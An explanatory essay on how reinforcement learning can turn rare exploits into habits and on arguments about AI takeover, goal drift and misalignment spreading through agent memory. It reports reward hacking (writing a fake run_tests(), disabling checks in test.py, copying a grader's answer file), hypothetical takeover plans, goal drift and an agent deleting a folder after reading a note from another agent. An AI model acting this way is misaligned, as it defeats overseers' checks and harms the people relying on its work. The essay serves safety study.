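*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) and a later paper by Majka and El-Mhamdi are the basis for the third step. They examine the options whose proxy scores fall in the top fraction α, as α shrinks towards zero. If the true goal has heavier tails than the gap between proxy and goal, optimisation stays useful. As the gap's tails become heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero and then turns negative. In the worst case, the true value drops without limit. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

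They model training as choosing from the top fraction α of possible trained models, which is exactly what a quantilizer does with q equal to α. At any fixed α, a dangerous kind of model can therefore become at most 1/α times more common than it was in the base distribution. The worst results hold as α approaches zero, where this bound disappears, and the theorems don't show how close real training comes to that point.

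The fourth step moves from not knowing the tails to expecting bad ones, but the evidence is mixed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and Aouad and colleagues derive a stopping point from the amount of data, at least for ordinary chat answers. Capping the reward doesn't remove the worry, though, because a takeover might score 1 and have a true value of minus a billion, which is an enormous gap. Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can rule out extreme gaps where catastrophes are possible, but selection finds such an option only if its score is near the top.

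Only the fifth step of the argument concerns control. A system that goes badly wrong in the way the first four steps describe might write uselessly long answers or, like the boat in CoastRunners, circle a lagoon for points, and people could still switch it off. The conclusion that people would lose control depends on a further premise, that gaining control scores better than the alternatives. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They call the premise instrumental convergence and support it partly with theorems about power-seeking, but note that some philosophers dispute it.

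Whether the premise holds depends on the objective. A coding agent that scores 1 for passing its tests, and can pass them honestly, cannot score higher by seizing the company's servers, and doing so adds steps at which it could fail. Stronger selection should make that plan rarer, as it did for the rare action that 1% of ordinary options outscored. But if an agent's score is the money it makes over ten years, with no cap, control over the people who could shut it down might raise its expected score above anything it could achieve honestly. The same arithmetic would then push the probability of the plan towards 1. The premise also becomes more plausible when honest work rarely succeeds, because fewer ordinary options then outscore the plan.

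A rough penalty on attempts to gain control could make takeover attempts rarer while making the remaining ones harder to anticipate. The penalty only has to lower the scores of these plans below those of the honest options, and it may do so for most of them. Maier and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that developers cannot solve the problem this way because a formal description of such attempts would be another imperfect proxy. But the plans the penalty misses keep their scores, so selection then favours them, much as Ofria's test favoured organisms that copied faster only when it wasn't measuring them.

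As a remedy, they propose a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity. The quantilizer result supports some limit even without the fifth step, because it covers every kind of rare and harmful action. To set the limit, developers would need to know how likely such actions are in the base distribution. If the probability is one in a million, a thousand tests would probably not reveal any.

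## How reinforcement learning turns a rare success into a habit

Reinforcement learning makes a rewarded trick slightly more likely in the next batch of answers, where it may earn reward again. Over many batches, a trick that began in a tiny share of answers can end up in nearly all of them. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this effect because it leaves the policy unchanged, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance on the first draw has the same chance on the last.

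### One update, step by step

Developers increasingly train language-model agents with group-based methods, which compare each answer with other answers to the same question. A common one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes it, one update has four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to one question, say eight.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward, here 1 or 0.
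3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights, making answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

In the version that Lyu and colleagues used, a rewarded answer in a group of eight has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/8q), where q is the share of the group that earned reward. This gives:

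| Successes in the group of eight | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 5 | +0.72 | −1.21 |
| 8 | 0 | none to suppress |

Training reinforces a rewarded answer more than three times as strongly when it is the only success as when it is one of five successes. Lone successes are typical of hard tasks, so training on these tasks strongly reinforces lucky answers. The algorithm uses only the reward, so it reinforces a lucky exploit just as much as a lucky correct answer.

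If all eight answers fail, every advantage is exactly zero and the group provides nothing to learn from. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents on long household and shopping tasks and found that, early in training, every attempt failed in most groups.

An action that the policy never samples gets no direct reinforcement, however well it would have scored. Its probability can still change, because all actions depend on the same weights and reinforcing one may make others more or less likely.

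### Which loophole takes hold first

Lyu and colleagues define a trick's exposure as how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the grader accepts it. In one of their runs, 2.1% of the policy's answers were baseless claims that advanced algorithms had shown the answer to be correct, and the AI judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. With 256 answers in each training step, this trick would be rewarded about 3.3 times per step. The judge accepted another trick, a claim that unspecified theorems prove the answer, 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.6% of answers, so it would be rewarded about 1.4 times per step. The first trick should therefore spread first, even though the judge caught it more often, and it had done so by step 60.

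To test the idea more widely, the researchers had to vary the two rates separately. They fine-tuned a small language model, training it to imitate example answers. Most of the examples were its own correct solutions to maths problems, but the researchers replaced some with 14 kinds of worthless answer, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three copies of the model, so that a policy would produce a given trick often in one run and rarely in another, while the trick fooled the judge just as easily in both. They then trained the copies with GRPO for 300 steps, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. They counted a trick as exploited once the share of test answers in which it fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

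Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. In all 12, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which the researchers had recorded before training. The judge's error rate alone identified that trick in only six of these runs, and the policy's habits alone in two. Each trick had been rewarded in between 234 and 804 answers before it took hold, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took.

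No exploit took hold without being planted, because the original model produced these patterns too rarely. A judge that accepted every instance would still have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step, about one-seventieth of the rate for any trick that took hold first. The study therefore provides much more evidence about which of several available exploits will spread than about how an exploit first becomes available.

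The difficulty of the problems also mattered. Every case of exploitation came from training on problems that the original model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, some tricks didn't spread even with nearly five times the exposure that was enough on hard ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem. A trick also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. A trick accepted 61% of the time spreads when other answers are accepted 20% of the time, but becomes rarer when they are accepted 65% of the time. The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, which may explain some of the difference.

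The researchers then repeated four runs, using a rule to block one trick in each. In two, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the same trick as before took hold first. In the other two, they blocked the trick that had taken hold, and a different one replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure predicted the new outcome in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted trick fooled the judge 30% of the time, but the judge accepted 26% of all answers, so the trick had almost no advantage.

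Exposure at the start of training predicts only which exploit takes hold first. In six further trials by Lyu and colleagues, each with just two planted tricks, the one with higher exposure always took hold first. In four of these trials, the other trick fooled the judge more often. It later displaced the early leader in three of them, because once most answers in a group fool the judge, only a trick that fools it even more reliably can gain. In the fourth, it disappeared from the model's answers before this could happen, and the less effective trick remained. So longer training doesn't necessarily lead to the highest-scoring exploit, because an early habit can crowd out a better trick before the policy has tried it often enough.

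### Why the starting rate does not settle the timing

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) reported a much larger set of experiments, with 325 training runs on programming problems. In most runs, the model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its code, but it wasn't shown the function. The model could write its own run_tests() that approved anything, and the grader would accept the result. In other runs, the model could earn full reward by memorising the answers to a few visible examples. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step where at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

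Deng and colleagues found that a model's hacking rate before training did not determine when it reached onset. One policy that hacked more often at the start took much longer to reach onset than another that hardly hacked at all. The same starting model could also reach onset at very different times depending on the training recipe. Onset came earlier when the model wrote more answers per problem, which gives a rare hack more chances to appear, and when the easy problems came first. They suggest that putting easy problems first leaves the hard ones concentrated late in training, where correct answers are too scarce to compete with hacks.

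Luck also played a large part. When the researchers used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others with the same recipe, they were off by 24% on average. Their simulator did better. For each problem, it tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and it learns how a reward for an answer to one problem changes those chances on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights, and it predicted the median onset for eight new recipes on a model with 4 billion weights with an average error of 11.3%.

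These results seem to contradict those of Lyu and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Lyu and colleagues compared competing tricks within a single run, with the same model, problems and settings, whereas Deng and colleagues compared separate runs in which those conditions changed. Deng and colleagues also waited until half of all rollouts were hacks, while Lyu and colleagues waited only for a rise of five percentage points. A longer wait gives the training recipe and chance more time to affect the result. Finally, Deng and colleagues count some failed attempts as hacks, so their starting rate is not the same as exposure, which counts only tricks that the grader accepts.

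Starting rates matter in both studies, since the simulator starts from them. The combined results suggest that which exploit gets ahead depends largely on how often the policy produces it and how often the grader accepts it, while the recipe strongly affects how soon it dominates. A developer cannot conclude from either study that a model is safe because it rarely hacks at the start. In the runs with visible examples, clear cases of memorised answers were at first much rarer than ordinary bad code that happened to pass, yet memorised answers came to dominate.

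A low hacking rate during training does not offer much reassurance either. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a learned precursor to hacking that researchers can detect by probing the model directly. The precursor rose about 40 training steps before hacking did, and it helped predict later hacking even in models that still hacked very little.

### Traces of cheating in earlier training data

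Lyu and colleagues planted their tricks deliberately, but *Countdown-Code*, the study with the number puzzles and the editable test file, shows how the same thing can happen by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini for smaller models to imitate before reinforcement learning. When o4-mini couldn't find a correct expression, it occasionally cheated, for instance by making the test always report success. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the tests, including successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions that remained.

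After this imitation stage, the small models still hardly ever hacked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone, but when reinforcement learning followed imitation of the contaminated solutions, it hacked in 96% of its final answers. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the model correctly solved about 78% of the puzzles. Llama3.1-8B, however, never learned to hack, even though it was trained on the same contaminated examples.

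The examples may also have influenced how the models cheated. Nearly every hack by the contaminated Qwen model disabled the check in test.py. A smaller Qwen model that discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone never edited that file and always changed the target number instead. The difference in model size could also explain this, but the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on whichever version of a behaviour the policy already produces.

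This makes it harder to dismiss bad behaviour because it is rare. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to discover a trick from scratch if earlier training data has made it slightly more likely, and a developer who checks the model before reinforcement learning starts may see almost nothing wrong. The parallel with takeover is only partial, because models have read many stories about machines seizing power, whereas the cheating examples in *Countdown-Code* were complete, successful solutions to the same task that the models went on to practise.

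### How intermediate rewards make a rare strategy findable

Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs contained 76,800 rollouts. An action with a one-in-a-million chance per rollout would appear in about 7% of runs that size, and nearly always only once. The exploits in their study were rewarded hundreds of times before they became habitual, so a single success would probably not be enough.

Now suppose a strategy has four steps, the policy has an independent 1 in 100 chance of taking each one, and the grader gives a reward only after all four. The policy would complete the strategy on average once in 100 million attempts, so a run of 76,800 rollouts has less than a 0.1% chance of including a success. A formula that Yang and colleagues prove implies that the first success would take an average of about 12.5 million groups of eight rollouts, and this run has 9,600 groups.

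Suppose instead that the grader rewards each step separately. The first step would be rewarded about 768 times in the run even if training never made it more common, which is about as many rewards as the slowest exploits needed. Once the first step is a habit, nearly every attempt has a chance to take the second, which then appears about once in 100 attempts. The same happens with each later step, so learning four steps takes roughly four times as long as learning one, whereas without the intermediate rewards every extra step multiplies the wait by 100.

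An experiment in artificial evolution shows the same effect. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave populations of digital organisms extra computing time for performing logic operations. The hardest operation needed nearly 20 instructions working together precisely. According to Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, 23 of 50 populations evolved it when simpler operations also earned computing time, and it evolved only under those conditions. No particular intermediate operation was essential, so removing one would not have prevented the hardest operation from evolving.

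Zaman and colleagues then tested what would happen if harder operations earned no more reward than easy ones. They added parasites, programs that could infect a host only if they performed one of the same operations as the host. The hardest operation evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Hosts escaped infection by switching to operations that the parasites couldn't yet perform. The parasite populations kept their old abilities, so hosts couldn't escape by switching back. The same kind of pressure produced the later strategies in hide-and-seek.

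Developers also add intermediate rewards on purpose, because otherwise their models would never learn the hardest tasks. Yang and colleagues' method applies when every attempt in a group has failed, and it favours the attempts in which the agent reached more new situations. This improved results on the household and shopping tasks, although the attempts that explored more were not clearly closer to success. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes other remedies, including outside guidance that proposes behaviours the policy rarely samples. Such methods widen the range of behaviour that the policy can discover in training, so they may also help it to find any flaw in the grader.

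### What this means for takeover

A model does not normally complete a takeover during training, because developers do not give it a world that it could take over or a grader that would reward a takeover. Ordinary training therefore could not directly reinforce a completed takeover.

Training could still reinforce the components of a takeover strategy. An agent may earn reward for finding a security hole in an exercise, gaining access to a computer, persuading someone in a simulated negotiation or hiding a mistake from its grader. Developers intend some of these rewards. Training could also strengthen general dispositions, such as a tendency to seek reward. Many honest jobs need the same components, so an AI that has all of them may not tend to combine them into a plan against people.

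GRPO suppresses an answer only if the policy has produced it and the grader has scored it poorly, so it cannot directly suppress a takeover that the AI has never attempted in training. Developers can punish smaller offences and hope that the AI also learns to avoid takeovers. But in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra expects that if people caught an AI trying to seize control and gave it a large negative reward, this would probably make it more patient and calculating.

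Cotra also answers the argument that training can't produce what it never rewards, by arguing that an AI can plan. In Cotra's scenario, a company trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks in a laboratory, with no access to the outside world. Alex becomes good at understanding how the world works and making creative plans for long-term goals. The company then puts many copies to work on scientific research, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. At that point, taking control becomes the best strategy for most goals Alex might have, and Alex can work this out even though nothing like it was ever rewarded. The scenario assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training can produce a model like Alex, and that the companies take only basic precautions against takeover.

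Planning matters because the four-step calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and a plan links them. Suppose a model thinks of the whole plan once in 1,000 attempts and then takes each step with a probability of 90%. It would complete all four steps about once in 1,500 attempts, compared with once in 100 million when each step is a separate accident. These figures are invented, but the disagreement is mainly about the gap between them. Ordinary training on long tasks rewards an agent for following a plan through to the end, so 90% is easy to believe for a capable agent. It is much less clear how often an AI would think of such a plan and whether it would then choose it.

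A similar distinction comes up in a LessWrong discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*. The discussion is about the claim that reward only strengthens an AI's behaviour and doesn't become its goal. One commenter points out that the claim was about algorithms that learn without a model of the world, and doubts that it applies to any capable agent, because people and other capable agents also plan.

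Several groups have tested whether language models can combine skills they learned separately, with mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models good at individual maths skills, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them at once. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practising skills in isolation was not enough to teach models to combine them.

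Models get better at combining skills once they have seen some combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models whose fine-tuning included two-part problems then learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five parts. Models that had learned only the separate parts did not improve at all. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised one model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on the arithmetic puzzle behind *Countdown-Code* and found that the models could build kinds of expression that were not in their training, though some kinds remained hard.

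Other work suggests that models may need less initial ability. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, but not the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped them learn the combination and use it in new settings. *Primitives and Paths* concludes that training may be able to teach a model a task it has never completed, because the model may already have the component skills. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that its own results are in tension with this conclusion.

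The theoretical results are also inconclusive. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a result that reinforcement learning often succeeds only if the original model already gives the right solutions a reasonable probability. It also cites a proof that, in some settings, learning from final outcomes is not much harder than learning with feedback on every step. Where that proof applies, the four-step calculation overstates how much the lack of intermediate rewards would hinder training.

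Most of these experiments used small models and artificial problems. The most advanced agents train on long tasks that need many skills at once, so they have had far more practice at combining skills than the models that failed. That no training task rewards all the parts of a takeover together is therefore only weak protection with these agents. But in every successful experiment, the model was given a problem and a grader rewarded the right combination of skills. An AI assembling a takeover plan would have to set itself the problem and judge for itself whether the plan would work.

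## Why an agent that runs for a long time may consider harmful plans

An agent that works on its own for months has many occasions to set itself a problem that nobody gave it. That suggests an argument that a harmful idea will come up sooner or later, however unlikely it is at any particular moment:

1. An agent that runs for a long time produces a very large number of candidate ideas.
2. Any idea that is short to state has at least a small chance of coming up at each step.
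3. A simple harmful idea will therefore probably come up at least once.
4. If the agent has a memory, or can influence other copies of itself, once may be enough.

The online essay *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* makes a similar argument. It imagines an AI that receives 10 billion prompts a day and runs in loops, with each pass's prompt passed on to the next. Over a year, loops fall into a stable unaligned state about 300 times, or roughly once per 12 billion prompts. One of these loops happens to produce the idea of starting new loops with the same prompt, and the pattern begins to copy itself.

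### The arithmetic and what it assumes

An idea takes 20 bits to specify if 20 yes-or-no questions, each with evenly balanced answers, are enough to pick it out. If an n-bit idea has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of coming up at each step, a 20-bit idea has a chance of about one in a million per step, and a 63% chance of arising at least once in a million independent steps. Every 10 extra bits make an idea about a thousand times rarer. A 40-bit idea would almost certainly not arise in a million steps, but at 10 billion prompts a day it would come up about three times a year.

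The second premise is weaker than it looks, because an idea that takes few words to state may still take many bits. The number of bits depends on the agent's policy and situation. "Change how I am graded" is five words, but an agent adding up invoices may have far less than a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of it. An agent that has failed the same test 40 times and has just opened the folder containing the grader may have a much higher chance. The chance that the idea occurs at some point in a long run therefore depends mostly on the few steps where it is most likely.

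The steps are not independent either, because the same weights produce all of them. Suppose developers are 90% sure that training gave an agent a firm aversion to some idea. The chance that the idea arises on any given step is one in a trillion if the training worked and one in a thousand if it failed. The chance that it arises within a million steps is then about 10%, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that the training failed. The formula for independent steps would make the idea practically certain, because it applies the average chance on the first step, about one in 10,000, to every step. Running the agent beyond the first few thousand steps adds almost nothing, because the idea will probably have arisen by then if the training failed, and has a one-in-a-million chance of arising over a million steps if it worked. Running more copies adds little too, since they share the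 same weights.

The third premise therefore fails if the agent's aversion is stable. The length of a run matters if long runs weaken the aversion or lead the agent into situations that its training did not cover.

A simple idea can also require a complicated plan. "Take control of the data centre" is short, but a working plan needs the right software flaw, passwords and order of steps. If those details came to 200 bits, the chance of guessing them all would be less than one in 10⁶⁰. An agent would have to work them out from the short idea, so success depends on its ability and on whether it pursues the idea at all. Changing a grader may take a single line of code, which makes it much easier to act on.

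An agent can consider a harmful plan without choosing it. An agent that thinks of rewriting a test but decides against it has done no harm. Some safe behaviour, such as checking another agent's work for cheating, requires thinking about harmful plans.

### Takeover-inclusive search

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term takeover-inclusive search for a planning process that considers at least one takeover plan. Carlsmith lists it among the conditions an AI must meet before it could rationally try to take over. The AI must also be able to plan, its planning must drive its behaviour, and it must be consistent enough to carry a plan through. To include takeover in its search, it has to know enough about the world to recognise the routes to takeover and what it might gain. Carlsmith expects effective planners that are smarter than people to meet this condition by default.

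An AI searching for a plan might not consider takeover for either of two reasons. It might be an AI that would reject takeover anyway. Someone going to fetch a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea at once if it came up. Or the AI might have chosen takeover if it had thought of it. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who would profit from robbing an elderly neighbour and feel no guilt, but has never thought of doing it.

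The long-run argument mainly concerns AIs that would accept a harmful plan if they thought of it. Such an AI behaves well only because it has overlooked the plan, and thinking of it once may be enough to change its behaviour. An AI that would reject the plan can consider it many times without behaving differently, as long as its preferences hold.

Ordinary tests cannot easily distinguish the two AIs, because neither ever mentions takeover. Proposing the plan to the AI directly might reveal more, if the AI did not recognise the proposal as a test. Carlsmith also suggests that developers may one day be able to filter which plans an AI considers. Such a filter would matter most for an AI that would accept the plan, and it would have to keep working for as long as the AI ran.

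### Stepping back

An argument from 2024 gives a reason why long, difficult work might wear down an AI's good behaviour. It concerns unreflective alignment, which holds only as long as the AI does not examine its own values and try to resolve conflicts between them. The researcher who proposed the argument thinks that most current work aims for this kind of alignment, and that this is sensible, because alignment that survived any amount of reflection would be much harder to achieve. The drawback is that safety then depends on the AI never having certain thoughts. The argument has four steps:

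1. Long tasks require stepping back, which means abandoning an approach that has stopped looking promising and returning to the higher goal to choose another. An agent that never steps back gets stuck on one approach, and an agent that does it constantly never gets far with any.
2. This ability is likely to generalise widely, because almost every activity uses it. Within half a minute, a person may give up on a set of maths problems, go for a snack, fumble for the light switch and then fetch a phone to use as a torch.
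3. The most natural version of the ability is to step back whenever doing so would change what the agent does next. If an AI's obedience would not survive examination, examining it would change what the AI does. The same habit therefore leads the AI to ask whether it should be doing what people tell it.
4. Alignment that depended on not asking this question then breaks.

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) offers some support for the first step. It argues that in hard tasks such as original science, success depends on outcomes and requires an AI to overcome new and varied obstacles. An agent with a fixed routine would fail at the first obstacle its routine did not cover.

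The third step has a gap. An agent can't know whether reflection would change its mind until it reflects, so it can't follow the rule exactly. It has to rely on signs that something is wrong, such as repeated failure. Failure at a proof is a good reason to try another proof, but a much weaker reason to question whether to help the person who asked for the proof.

The proposer had three other doubts. First, the conclusion follows only if all four steps hold. Second, claims that an AI will need some human-like habit of mind to reach a given ability seemed to have a poor record, although ten minutes of searching turned up no concrete example of a failed claim. Third, people are a counterexample, because they change tactics easily within a task but often continue for years with a career or project without asking whether it still makes sense. AI systems with the same imbalance could do very useful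 research and rarely examine their values.

A critic answered this last doubt by pointing out that people usually step back and reconsider their plans after a failure, and that their life plans are fairly easy and rarely fail outright. Difficult research often fails completely, so an AI doing it would have reason to step back much further. The proposer agreed that this significantly weakened the comparison with people, having realised that failures in alignment research had led to doubts about whether to do it at all. One suggested remedy is to train an AI to notice its recent mistakes quickly but not to get better at questioning decisions it made long ago. Against this, it was objected that an agent unable to notice old mistakes could solve only moderately hard problems.

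Seth Herd, who writes about AI agents with memory, describes a similar worry using an imagined agent called SuperClaude. It is reliably kind, and its developers have trained it to reason carefully about its tasks. When it finishes part of a job, it asks why it was doing that part, which leads it back to the user's request. It may stop there and hand over the results, or it may go on to ask why it follows users' requests, a question to which its training gave it no clear answer.

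To settle the matter, SuperClaude might imagine situations far outside its training, such as how its goals would apply if it ran the world. Herd warns that goals that looked kind in training could generalise badly to such situations. For example, SuperClaude might conclude that harmlessness matters above all and requires forcing people to be safe. It might instead keep its kind goals or see no reason to question them. Herd does not claim to know which outcome is more likely. As of September 2025, he had found no experiments that directly tested the effects of such reasoning.

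In both arguments, the dangerous idea arises from the agent's normal way of working rather than by chance. If the arguments are right, the rate of harmful ideas on short tasks could be low and still be a poor predictor of the rate on long ones.

### Whether a capable agent plans with everything it knows

The arguments about stepping back assume that an agent that pursues goals skilfully in its work will reason the same way about everything else. Two researchers dispute this in the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*. Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their outcomes.

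One of them, Matt, imagines an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning project, setting objectives, testing ideas and revising its plans. It knows how to hack into a server to get more GPUs, the chips that run AI models, but sees no reason to. Matt argues that training could produce such an AI by teaching it to combine human-like habits in new ways, without making it search through everything it knows. If so, an AI that knows a lot would not necessarily use all of that knowledge in planning.

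Matt's opponent replies that research constantly requires an AI to notice what it lacks and get it. The AI would practise this in thousands of settings, so it would be odd if the habit didn't extend to getting GPUs. The opponent adds that a truly original six-month project would contain at least ten parts that differ more from the AI's training than hacking the server does. Matt had no ready answer but doubted that intuitions about what counts as "different" were the best guide to how training generalises, and the two published the dialogue unfinished.

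In the LessWrong discussion *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, a commenter likewise objects to describing capable agents' goals as desired outcomes plus fixed constraints. Another comment points out that an AI's goals may drift once it understands a subject more deeply, because the concepts it used to frame those goals have changed.

The reply about GPUs is a good reason to think the AI could come up with the hack, but a weaker reason to think it would be inclined to use it, because training may repeatedly punish hacking while rewarding original research. Even so, it is risky to rely on an AI failing to think of something, since the most useful research agents will be those that notice unusual ways around an obstacle.

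### What happens as tasks get longer

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on office-style computing work that offered both honest solutions and shortcuts. One task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's answer file, and copied the answers in two steps.

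Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. A constant chance of cheating on each task would instead produce a steady rise. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, which is the first where agents cannot check their own answers, because the grader uses hidden data or measurements. Longer chains may therefore lead to more cheating because they put agents in a new situation, not because they have more steps. The data are limited, since each model attempted only five chains of each length. The average cheating rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

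Difficulty had a clearer effect. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, false leads and tighter limits, and left the shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions now took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. Cheating increased in all 13 models:

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
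| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are not statistically significant on their own, but the pattern across all the models is. It suggests that a trained aversion to cheating that holds while honest work is easy can weaken when the work becomes hard. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the cheating came with an explicit justification, and they often presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. An aversion to cheating may not help if the agent does not classify a shortcut as cheating.

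The type of training also made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same design and initial training data, but V3 then learned mostly from examples, while R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning. V3 cheated on 0.6% of the standard tasks and R1-Zero on 13.9%.

Long runs could also cause goal drift, in which an agent departs from the goal in its instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions gave an agent a main goal of cutting emissions, but told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers then measured whether the agent returned to its main goal by buying low-emission shares and selling the others. They wanted early signs of intrinsification, in which an AI comes to treat a means, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent goal.

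All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

The agents seem to have copied the pattern of behaviour in their own history, though Arike and colleagues consider the evidence for this only suggestive. The amount of text was not the main cause of the drift, since the models generally drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of replies.

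Newer models are better at keeping to their assigned goal, but many can still drift from it when they take over from an agent that has drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, sent agents 30 quarters of news and messages urging them to give up profit for the environment. All the newer models kept almost perfectly to their goal. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted and showed them its history. Several continued to pursue the wrong goal. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the goal correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. In a simulated emergency department, most models recovered fully, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

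In these experiments, agents drifted towards a goal that was already part of the setup, so none had to invent a harmful one. Drift can also protect people, because an agent that loses track of its goals cannot carry out a long secret plan. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that hold their goals more firmly may be harder to correct and better at sustained deception.

Very long runs can also break down in ways that have little to do with goals. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) discusses Vending-Bench, in which models manage a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered, and these breakdowns had no clear connection with running out of room for text. The survey also warns that compaction, in which an agent's software condenses earlier text to save space, can silently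 erase some of that text. An agent could lose a written restriction this way and keep working without it, though an aversion stored in its weights would remain.

### How one instance's goal could reach others

Memory strengthens the fourth premise, because a note from one session can influence every later session that reads it. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how this could make a rare disposition common. Most passing thoughts don't affect later sessions, but if an instance (one running copy of a model) adopts a long-term goal, it has a reason to make later instances share it.

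The post describes a hypothetical AI that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it leaves a note for later instances in a memory that people cannot read. Over time the concern grows until the AI tries to take power over the company. Tests before release might miss this, because developers would struggle to reproduce the long history that determined which notes survived. Redwood Research called the threat speculative at the time and had seen no clear examples.

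Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes misalignment spreading between AI instances during deployment as the most plausible way in the near future for a model to start working consistently against its developers. The post still considers this quite unlikely with current models, because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. An AI might adopt an ambitious goal only when a real job gives it more computing power and freedom than any test did. It could then spread the goal through shared code or the internet, or run an unauthorised copy of itself and alter other instances' instructions. As a real example of spread, the post cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research found that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company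 risk report that explicitly discussed such spread.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmful goal can pass from one agent to another through memory. In each run, a prompt made one agent misaligned in a situation where it could not yet act. A fresh agent with an ordinary prompt then received that agent's memory, an unrelated task and the means to act. In one scenario, the misaligned agent regarded a folder as a security threat but had no permission to delete it, so it left a note. The fresh agent, whose task was to save some code changes, read the note and deleted the folder, which held the team's only copy of its operating guides.

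The fresh agent carried out the harmful goal in 58% of runs when the misaligned agent's prompt had stated the goal. The rate was 18% when the prompt had described only what the agent cared about, with no goal or instruction to leave notes, and zero without a misaligned prompt. These figures concern what happens once an earlier agent has such a goal, and they are high enough to make the fourth premise credible. They don't measure how often such goals would arise naturally, because Das and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that produced the behaviour.

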